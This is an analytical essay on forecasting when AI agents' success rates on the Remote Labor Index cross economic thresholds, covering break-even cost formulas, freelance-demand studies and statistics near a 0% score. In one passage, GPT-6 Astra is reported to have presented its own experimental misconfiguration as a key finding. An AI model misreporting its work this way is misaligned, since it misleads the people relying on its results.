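# Forecasting when AI agents cross economic thresholds from success rates near the floor

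## What is being forecast, and from what data

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out work over many steps by itself. It opens files, runs software, looks at the result and continues until it has something to hand over. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes to the required standard. Some recent benchmarks consist of work that people do for pay. Companies and governments want to know when agents will do enough of that work to matter economically, and a rising score on such a benchmark looks like a way to estimate the date.

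The best agents often complete only a few percent of a new benchmark of this kind. Near 0%, called the floor, agents solve so few tasks that their scores barely reflect real differences between them. A forecaster at that point has to estimate a date from a handful of successes. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, is a good case to study because the best score has since risen well above the floor, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

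### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, a joint project of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The benchmark has 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork had already completed. Each project has a written brief, input files, and the finished work that a professional produced from them. In one example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and photorealistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Other projects involve animated advertisements, floor plans, audio editing, data analysis or web applications. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9, and a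 few projects took more than 100 hours.

How the projects were chosen affects how well the score represents remote work in general. Mazeika and colleagues started from Upwork's 64 categories of work. They removed work that needs a physical presence, work whose results take a long time to show (such as search-engine optimization), and work that graders could not easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). That left 43 categories. They then collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, added a few dozen from other sources, and after several rounds of review kept 240 projects in 23 categories. They also excluded projects that require talking to the client, so customer service and tutoring do not appear. Mazeika and colleagues call the result highly representative of remote knowledge work. That is fair for the length of the projects, which matches a random sample from Upwork,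 but less so for the type of work, since 41 of the 64 categories are missing.

Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and give it a 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it meets the brief as well as the professional's work and the client would accept it, and a 3 if it is also better overall. The success rate, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that earn a 2 or a 3, so a nearly acceptable animation counts the same as an empty file. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, three graders vote on each project and agree 94.4% of the time. When nearly every project fails, this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them.

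Because so few projects pass, the team also uses a relative measure. Graders compare two agents' attempts at the same project and pick the one closer to completing it. The team turns these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The team has published only 10 of the 240 projects, to keep developers from training on the test. The *Remote Labor Index* entry in the benchmark catalog of Epoch AI, a research group, still has the grade "Not enough info", so the index lacks an outside assessment of its quality.

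### The scores so far

The scores up to July 2026 come from the organizers, and Scale Labs did the human grading. Later scores come from a comparison table on *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest widely available model. The Fable and Opus models below are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 | Mazeika and colleagues |
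| Opus 4.6 (in Claude Cowork) | 4.17% | between October 2025 and July 2026 | Scale Labs |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | July 2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | July 2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Fable 5 | 16.1%, later 15.8% | July 2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | model from September 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | model from September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | model out by late October 2026 | Anthropic |
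| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 | Anthropic |

Fable 5 has two scores because its evaluation stopped partway. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, and most press coverage gave 16.1%, or 35 successes out of 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had finished all 240. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs have since listed 15.8%, or 38 out of 240. Most likely, evaluators ran the remaining 22 projects once Anthropic restored access, and Fable 5 succeeded on three of them. The 15.8% score is better for forecasting because it has the same denominator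 as the rest of the series.

The dates in the last four rows are less precise than those above them because they are model release dates, and the tests were run at some unstated time afterward. Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra is dated September 3, from the launch reported by Franzen (2026) in *Welcome to the AGI era*. For Opus 5.5, the best available bound is October 23, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) were already ranking it in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2 was released on November 9 with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Ordering the series by model release gives several small steps in the autumn and then a large one, whereas ordering it by the date Anthropic published its table takes the record straight from 15.8% to 41.3%.

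It is also unclear who graded those four scores. Anthropic's product page refers readers to a system card for its methods and does not name the graders. The choice of grader matters because an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried out scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. Anthropic's scores almost certainly cover all 240 projects, including the private ones, because 17.9%, 20.8%, 21.3% and 41.3% are what 43, 50, 51 and 99 successes out of 240 would give. Only about one in four figures with a single decimal place matches a whole number of successes out of 240, so four matches are unlikely to be luck.

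The organizers gave the agents better software and larger budgets between October 2025 and July 2026, so the rise across the series does not come from the models alone.

### Curves, ceilings and log-odds

Forecasters get from a series of scores to a date by fitting a curve and following it forward. For anything measured as a share, the usual choice is an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. The level at which it flattens is the ceiling. No success rate can go above 100%, but the ceiling may sit lower if some tasks stay out of reach or if graders keep rejecting a share of adequate work. The commonest S-curve is the logistic:

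p(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In this formula, p is the success rate at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets how steep the rise is, and t₀ is the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling.

This curve is hard to read near the floor, because 1% and 3% look alike on a chart that runs to 100%. The log-odds scale spreads low success rates out. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a 2.5% success rate has log-odds of ln(0.025/0.975), or about −3.7, and a 50% rate has log-odds of 0. Going from 2.5% to 5% covers 0.72 units on this scale, while going from 50% to 52.5% covers 0.10.

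There is a second reason to use it. When the ceiling is 100%, the logistic formula rearranges to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t₀)

and this is a straight line in time, with slope k, that passes through zero on the date t₀. Fitting an S-curve then comes down to drawing a line through points. The convenience depends on the ceiling. If L is really 60%, the points follow a nearly straight line while scores are low and bend away from it later.

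Some forecasts of AI progress use a different quantity, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. Center for AI Safety researchers found that this assumption fails on the Remote Labor Index, where the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the professional's working time increases. Current models cannot transcribe music to a professional standard, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The researchers therefore kept the automation rate as their main measure, and a forecast built on the index has to start from that rate.

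### What a crossing-date forecast needs

A crossing date is the date on which a measured quantity first reaches a stated threshold. To forecast it, a forecaster has to choose the measure and the threshold, pick a curve that connects past scores to future ones, and give an interval around the predicted date. If any of these is missing, no one can check the forecast later.

Suppose a forecaster in July 2026 wants to predict when the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index will reach 50%, a round number with no special economic meaning. The forecaster has two scores, 2.5% from October 2025 and 15.8% from July 2026. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% through those points reaches 50% in early 2027, while a straight line in percentage points reaches it in mid-2028. The choice of curve alone moves the date by more than a year. Both curves were well below the actual best score in November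 2026, which was 41.3%. The logistic curve gave about 31% for that month and the straight line about 22%.

Forecasters can express this kind of error in advance with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. They cannot estimate one from two points, because a line fits any two points perfectly and leaves no scatter from which to estimate how far off it may be. The published scores do not help much either, because Scale Labs reports each automation rate without a confidence interval, even though 2.5% represents only six successful projects.

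### What agents can do and how widely people use them

The automation rate measures what agents can do in a test, so a forecast of it does not predict how many clients will hand their projects to agents. In *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, a review that covers the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks, Epoch AI argues that even high scores would not mean the end-to-end automation of digital professions. The tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas a working designer also has to find out what the client wants. Epoch AI expects that high scores would go with people delegating more work to AI and doing less by hand.

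Evidence that AI use lags behind benchmark scores is easy to find, but the causes of the lag are disputed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI systems keep saturating new benchmarks while their economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They attribute part of the gap to the benchmarks. Developers often calibrate them against earlier AI systems instead of people, restrict them to work that is easy to grade, and sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. The Remote Labor Index avoids much of this criticism because it uses professional reference work, human graders and private projects. It cannot measure whether clients trust an agent, know how to brief one, or bother to try one.

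Hong and colleagues also tested AI models on their own group's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but they score only 17.9% and 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference may come from scoring, since Hong and colleagues gave partial credit and the index does not. Both models would therefore pass a 50% threshold on the first test and fall far short of it on the second.

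Forecasters who study use directly work instead with sales or numbers of users, often with a diffusion model, which describes how a product spreads through a population of possible adopters. The best-known example, the Bass model, also produces an S-curve, but its ceiling is the number of people who will ever adopt the product, and it doesn't include success on a test. People can also start using agents before their success rate is high. A client who can quickly recognize bad work may find it worthwhile to try an agent that fails more often than it succeeds, and hire a freelancer for whatever the agent gets wrong.

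## What counts as crossing an economic threshold

An economic threshold is a stated level of success, cost or use at which agents start to change how people buy or do work. Forecasters use the term for different events, which can happen years apart. Some mean that a benchmark score reaches a round number such as 50%. Others mean the break-even point, beyond which a client saves money on average by trying an agent before hiring a person. The term can also refer to a change in the market, such as a given fall in the number of freelance jobs posted.

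### Round-number scores

A round-number threshold is easy to check on a leaderboard, but the date on which agents reach it depends heavily on the benchmark. In February 2026 Epoch AI compared the Remote Labor Index with GDPval, OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, Mercor's set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best scores were then 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. The GDPval score is the share of tasks on which expert judges rated the AI's work at least as good as a professional's.

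Epoch AI attributes the low Remote Labor Index score to the length of the projects and to models' weakness with images, audio and video. The later finding that success on the index does not fall as projects get longer favors the second explanation. Length is also a poor guide to price. The average Remote Labor Index project took professionals 29 hours, and clients paid about $600 for it. The average APEX-Agents task took 2 hours, but two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than $600. A client deciding whether to use an agent needs to know prices, which a success rate does not include.

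### When trying an agent first pays

Suppose a client needs a project that a freelancer would do for H dollars. The client can let an agent try it first, which costs a, and then spend v on checking the result. With probability p the work is good and the client is finished. Otherwise the client sees that it is bad, throws it away and hires the freelancer after all. The average cost of this route is

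a + v + (1 − p)H

and hiring the freelancer straight away costs H. Trying the agent first is cheaper when a + v + (1 − p)H < H, which simplifies to

p > (a + v) / H

The client is paying a + v for a chance p of saving H, and when H is large a small chance is enough.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) provides realistic values for H. It values its 240 projects at $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. (It also reports an average of $632.60, which doesn't match that total, but using it would lower the thresholds below by less than two percentage points.) The median is only $200 because a few very expensive projects raise the average. Suppose an agent's attempt costs either $50 or $150, and checking it costs $30. The break-even success rate for a $600 project is then 80/600, or about 13%, with the $50 attempt and 180/600, or 30%, with the $150 attempt. For a $200 project, the rates are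 40% and 90%.

These thresholds lead to very different crossing dates. Fable 5 passed 13% in July 2026 with a score of 15.8%. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, passing 30% and narrowly passing 40%. No agent is close to 90%. These dates assume that each model could do its work within the assumed budget, which is doubtful for the newest ones. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using on many tasks.

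The threshold also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI at a given level of performance is falling by a factor of 13 a year. At that rate a $50 attempt would cost about $4 a year later, and the break-even rate on a $600 project would drop from 13% to under 6%. Further price cuts would make little difference, because the $30 cost of checking keeps the threshold from falling below 5%. A forecaster who keeps the threshold at 13% will therefore predict too late a date for any agent whose success rate holds steady while its price falls. This does not carry over to the best available agent, because each new top model tends to arrive at a high price.

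Clients who know which jobs suit an agent can save money long before its average success rate reaches the threshold, because they do not have to try it on everything. Manus succeeded on 6 of 240 projects. If those six had all come from one kind of work that made up 30 of the projects, its success rate there would have been 20%, well above the 13% threshold. A forecast based on the average therefore estimates when clients would save money by trying agents on every project.

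### Failures that nobody notices

The formula above assumes that the client catches every failure. Let m be the share of failures that the client misses, and D the amount that a missed failure ends up costing. The average cost of trying the agent first becomes a + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mD], and the break-even point becomes

p > 1 − (H − a − v) / (H + m(D − H))

With m = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula. The table compares the two cases, using an example in which the client misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs ten times the price of the project.

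| Price of the project | Cost of the agent's attempt | Break-even, all failures caught | Break-even, one failure in ten missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $50 | 13% | 54% |
| $600 | $150 | 30% | 63% |
| $200 | $50 | 40% | 68% |
| $200 | $150 | 90% | 95% |

No score on the index so far would pass any threshold in the last column. Those thresholds are somewhat too strict, because freelancers also make mistakes that clients miss, and the expected cost of those mistakes belongs in H. They also depend on D being large. If a poster has a flaw that no one minds, D is close to zero and missing the failure saves the client money.

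A more general version of this reasoning appears in work on why people take up AI agents. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, add up the cost of a task from the time it takes, the effort of switching between applications (which they call friction), and the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure. They then ask when an agent becomes cheaper than an ordinary chat assistant. The answer is a reliability threshold:

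R(agent) ≥ R(chat) + K / C

Here R is the probability of success, K is the extra time and friction of using the agent instead of chat, and C is the average cost of a failure. Replacing the chat assistant with a freelancer yields the break-even formula. The freelancer's reliability is 1, K is a + v − H, and a failure that the client catches costs H, so the threshold is 1 + (a + v − H)/H, or (a + v)/H.

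Whether costly failures raise or lower the threshold depends on what the agent is compared with. If an agent is slower than chat, K is positive, and a higher cost of failure lowers the threshold because each failure avoided is worth more. Alpay and Alpay conclude that tasks with very costly failures favor earlier use of agents. But when the comparison is with a professional, K is negative whenever the agent is cheaper, and costly failures raise the threshold. Their conclusion therefore does not apply to when agents replace freelancers. Their time series is also synthetic, so the framework defines a threshold but does not show where it lies.

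### The index's own money measures

Mazeika and colleagues define two dollar measures alongside the automation rate. One is "dollars earned", the total that professionals charged for the projects an agent completes successfully. It can differ a lot from the automation rate because project prices vary widely. Six successes at the median price would earn $1,200, while a single success on one of the largest projects would earn more than $10,000.

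The other measure, called autoflation, is the percentage fall in the cost of completing all 240 projects when each one is done by the professional or by the cheapest successful AI attempt, whichever costs less. If no AI attempt succeeded, the professional's price is used.

This is close to a break-even calculation, but it leaves out the client's costs for failed attempts and for checking the work, as if the client knew in advance which projects the agent would get right. It also uses the cheapest success among all the agents tested, so it can be higher than any one agent could achieve. The next table compares it with the result for a client who tries one agent on all 240 projects, paying $50 per attempt and $30 to check each one, assuming that the agent succeeds on projects of average price.

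| Automation rate | Successes | Saving as autoflation counts it | Saving for a client who tries the agent on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6 | 2.3% | −10.8% |
| 15.8% | 38 | 14.5% | 2.5% |
| 41.3% | 99 | 37.8% | 27.9% |

At a 2.5% success rate, the index's measure, autoflation, is already slightly positive, even though the client in the last column would pay almost 11% more than before. Autoflation has no break-even point because it cannot be negative. A forecaster who wants a break-even point has to include the costs of failed attempts and of checking.

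### Cases where the success rate misleads

Some work is so easy to check that an agent can break even with a very low success rate. If a client can see at a glance whether a logo is usable, and each attempt costs $2 to make and $3 of the client's time to check, the break-even success rate on a $200 job is 2.5%. The best score on the index in October 2025 was also 2.5%, which most people took to mean that agents were useless for this kind of work.

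Tax advice shows the opposite problem. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tax work, describes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A client would have no reason to question that answer. The omission could cost her up to $37,500 at a 15% tax rate. If such advice costs $600 from a professional and $80 from an agent, and one failure in ten leads to a loss of that size, the agent needs a success rate of about 88% to break even.

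Epoch AI's October test on its own staff's work, which covered six models and 11 tasks according to Mantell and Stewart, is harder to classify. Hong and colleagues consider it fine to automate a task when a model gets a full score on their grading checklist. The best models fell short of that, averaging 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports a November test of those two models and four others on Epoch's work, in which none met the standard for an employee's work.

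An agent that never meets the standard can still save time if a person can repair its work faster than starting from scratch. Let s be the share of the human cost that a failed attempt saves. Trying the agent first then pays when

p + (1 − p)s > (a + v) / H

and for an agent that always fails this becomes s > (a + v)/H. If a task takes $600 of an employee's time, the attempt costs $50 and careful checking costs $100, the agent pays as long as it cuts the remaining work by more than a quarter. A checklist score of 65% doesn't reveal s, because the missing items may be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

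Their examples also show how much depends on checking. Fable 5.1 drew a graph so crowded that any designer would see the problem immediately. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It reported those failures as a key finding about the models, and an editor could easily have published it. Epoch AI expects checking to take up a growing share of people's time as agents do more of the work, which would keep v high even while a falls.

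The standard depends on whom the agent would replace. An organization that would otherwise hire a contractor may accept work that it would ask one of its own employees to revise, in which case the agent would cross the threshold at a lower quality.

### What happened to freelance demand

Clients on Upwork changed their behavior well before agents could do the index's projects. WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), an account of research at Washington University's business school, reports that freelance work and income declined after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Reshef and Hui, who led the research, first studied writing, proofreading and copy editing. They chose freelancers because clients can move short-term work to AI much faster than employers can change their staff.

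Later estimates of the effect vary widely. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites one study in which demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50%, while demand for work such as building chatbots held steady or rose. A study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by only about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. Both results can be true, because individual skills can lose much more demand than the broad categories that contain them. Whether a threshold such as "a 10% fall in demand" has already been crossed can therefore depend on how a forecaster groups the work.

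Siddiq and Zhang also found that clients kept hiring but gave more weight to price, a change that a count of jobs would miss. Freelancers' profiles, education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate they asked for became more useful.

Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms, adds that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. In the break-even formula, expensive projects cross first if a and v stay the same, but a and v are probably lower for small jobs. Someone who needs a short text translated can use a chat assistant they already have and judge the result in a minute or two, so a + v is close to zero. The report also gives counts by the data firm Vollna, in which postings fell in 11 of 12 categories during 2025, including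 32% in writing and 27% in IT and networking. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, and these counts cannot separate the effect of AI from other reasons clients hired less.

OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study on November 10, 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* describes a shift in the kinds of work clients ask for, new combinations of skills within a job, and larger budgets for projects that involve AI. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures. Compared with other postings of the same type in the same month, AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher, and freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, so the AI-related jobs were bigger but paid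 about the same per hour.

These figures are weak evidence about how demand responds to better agents. They are associations, and clients with large projects may be more likely to mention AI. They cover only posted jobs, so they miss any job that a client gave to an AI instead. The price and hours data end in April 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%, so the study cannot show how clients reacted to Fable 5 or anything after it. Both publishers also have a commercial interest in the result, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork runs the marketplace.

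### Whether organizations set the pace

Alpay and Alpay assume that people eventually use an agent for every task on which it brings a net benefit. If so, forecasters can use the break-even date to predict use, with some delay. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue against this kind of inference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. On this view, a firm may need years to change its procedures and responsibilities after agents become good enough, and forecasters can learn little about that delay from benchmark scores.

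OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a framework covering 921 occupations, argues that AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. Customers may want to deal with a person, or an institution may need someone who is accountable. Lower costs may also increase demand so much that employment grows. In a 12-week experiment with 850 users, Alpay and Alpay varied how deeply an AI tool was integrated into users' existing software. Users with the deepest integration switched between applications 2.8 times an hour, compared with 8.3 times for those with a standalone tool, and their use approached its ceiling about twice as fast. This suggests that how an organization installs a tool can greatly affect how quickly people adopt it.

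The best reply is that limited capability may explain the delay after all. If the best agents still produce work that an employer would have to reject or revise, that is enough to explain why employers have handed over little of it, without any organizational cause. Hong and colleagues make this point about their own results, and they have one small case in which an agent did become good enough. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Freelance writing also fell quickly after ChatGPT, without clients having to reorganize anything. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that by August 2026, one in five US workers in a survey of 1,106 employed adults said that AI did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor.

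This reply is convincing for freelance work, where a client who prefers an agent doesn't post the job, but less convincing for large employers. Epoch AI is a small research group that studies AI, and a bank or a hospital would probably take much longer to hand the same chart over to AI. The survey also doesn't show how much work those respondents had moved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so they don't attribute the whole delay to organizations.

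If capability was the obstacle, use should rise soon after agents are well past break-even. If organizations were the obstacle, use should stay low for years. On the assumptions used above, Fable 5.2 is far beyond the 13% success rate that a $600 freelance project requires when the client can catch the failures. Large, easily checked projects on Upwork are therefore a good place to test the two explanations during 2027.

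## What a success rate near zero can and cannot show

A benchmark has a floor effect when agents of clearly different ability get nearly the same score because almost all of them fail almost every task. When each agent succeeds on only a handful of tasks, luck can explain most of the difference between two agents' scores. The score also doesn't reflect progress when an agent gets much better at the work without finishing more of it to the required standard. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce the sampling noise, but it would hardly help detect this hidden progress, because the agent's true success rate is still close to zero.

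### Six projects out of 240

Manus's 2.5% score in October 2025 represents six successes in 240 projects. If those projects are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar freelance work, the Wilson formula, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 5.3% for the share of the pool Manus could have done. That means Manus might have been able to do anywhere from one project in 87 to one in 19.

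The first scores were still good evidence that agents could not yet do 10% of such projects. An agent that could do 10% would succeed on about 24 of the 240 and would almost never succeed on six or fewer.

Success rates this low were poor evidence about which agent was best. The six agents that Mazeika and colleagues tested succeeded on six, five, five, four, three and two projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with a third of Manus's score, but if two equally good agents had eight successes between them, all on different projects, chance would split those successes 6–2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time. A gap this large is even more likely to arise by chance between the best and worst of six agents. GPT-5's score doubled from 0.8% to 1.7% when the team ran it through different software, but that is a difference of only two projects. The ranking also depends on the measure, since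 GPT-5 earned $1,180 from its four successes while Grok 4 earned $858 from five.

Success rates near zero are less certain for forecasting than they look on a percentage scale. On the log-odds scale, where a logistic curve becomes a straight line, the interval around the early score of 2.5% is 1.6 units wide, compared with 0.5 for Fable 5.2's 41.3%. In percentage points, the early interval is the narrower one, at about 4 points compared with about 12. The least certain scores therefore fix the start of the line, and their uncertainty carries through to any crossing date.

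An agent with a true success rate of p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate compatible with n straight failures at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Zero successes in 240 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.25%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 straight failures. Ten straight failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 26% (the rule gives 30%).

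The analysis so far treats the choice of projects as random, but Manus's score could also change if it attempted the same 240 projects again. How much it would change depends on how Manus's chance of success varies across projects. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average pass rate does not reveal this variation. Manus would score 2.5% on every run if it could always complete the same six projects and never the others. If it instead had a 2.5% chance on each project, its score would typically move by two or three projects between runs. Repeated runs would distinguish these cases, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that published agent scores too often come from a single run.

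### Thirty-five steps in a row

Hidden progress is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose a project consists of n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability r, and one wrong step ruins the project. If the steps fail independently, the success rate is

p = rⁿ

The table shows what this gives for a project of 35 steps.

| Reliability per step | Success rate on the project | Expected successes out of 240 |
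|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0004% | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.04% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 6 |
| 95% | 17% | 40 |
| 97.5% | 41% | 99 |
| 99% | 70% | 169 |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 70% to 80% makes a third fewer mistakes, but its score on the index almost certainly stays at zero. An agent that improves from 95% to 97.5% finishes 59 more projects. Someone watching only the score would miss the first improvement and see the second as a breakthrough.

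The middle rows closely resemble the index's own record of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3%, but much of the resemblance comes from how the illustration is set up. It uses 35 steps because a 90% success rate per step then gives 2.5% overall. Ten steps at 69% would give the same result, and so would 100 steps at 96.4%. From there, halving the error rate per step roughly takes the square root of the overall success rate, whatever the number of steps. The square root of 2.5% is 15.8%, and the square root of that is 39.8%. So the match shows only that the scores are consistent with two halvings of an error rate that nobody has measured, one over nine months and the next over four.

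### Whether agents really fail one step at a time

The model assumes that every step is equally risky, that steps fail independently, and that mistakes cannot be corrected. There is some evidence on each assumption.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) makes the best-known case for something like the chain. It uses results from METR, an evaluation organization that tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related research, and recorded how long each took a skilled human. Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

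The hypothesis of a constant failure rate predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He had fitted his curves without a formal statistical comparison and said that someone should do one. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% lengths are 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% lengths. A constant failure rate predicts about 3 times, so the data were already slight evidence against the hypothesis.

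In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a curve with an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is lower when the rate falls as the task goes on. For every model, k was below 1, typically around 0.6. The difference matters most when success rates are near zero. On a task ten times as long as one an agent completes half the time, the agent would succeed 0.1% of the time with a constant failure rate, but about 6% of the time with k at 0.6. Ord adds that the data are insufficient to determine which curve is right for very short or very long tasks, so neither figure is very reliable.

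This pattern can appear even if agents don't settle into a task and make fewer mistakes, for a reason Ord gave in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 1,000 minutes. By the 100-minute mark, agents have failed nearly all of the hard half and hardly any of the easy half, so the overall failure rate starts high and then drops sharply, although it is constant on every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that curves of the usual kind, unless they are unusually steep, are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

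Zhao also tested whether a step is as reliable in a long task as in a short one. The tasks were chains of small calculations, each using the previous answer, and a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times at each length. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three more experiments found the same kind of drop, including one on a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The largest part of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Small models doing arithmetic are very different from agents doing freelance design, but a freelance project with many input files also gives an agent more to keep track of. Per-step reliability measured on short tasks probably overestimates reliability on long ones.

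The Remote Labor Index results are harder to reconcile with the chain model. If the number of steps grew in proportion to the professional's working hours, a project twice as long as one with a 41% success rate would have a success rate of about 17%. The Center for AI Safety found instead that success stays flat or rises slightly with working time. The model can fit this result only if the steps that agents struggle with have little to do with how long a person needs.

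The failures also look more systematic than random. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations and found that about 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, with some in more than one category. A corrupted file fits the chain, since one bad step spoils an otherwise finished job, but a childlike drawing made of basic shapes doesn't, because an agent that can't draw will fail that project every time. The early successes were also concentrated, mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. So the first 2.5% more likely came from agents often succeeding at a few kinds of project and always failing at many others than from a uniform 90% reliability.

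Recovering from mistakes probably changes the arithmetic most. In the example of 35 steps at 90% each, if the agent notices half of its mistakes and redoes those steps once, its success rate rises from 2.5% to about 14%, even though it is no better at doing any step the first time. If it notices nine mistakes in ten, the rate is 51%. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building plan or playing a game, so better checking is a plausible source of some of the later gains.

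Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out the general case. Their procedure keeps each result that passes a check and retries the step when the check rejects it. If the check rejects an attempt with probability ρ, the agent gets R attempts per step, and a share α of accepted results is wrong, then the chance of getting all N steps right is at least

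[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

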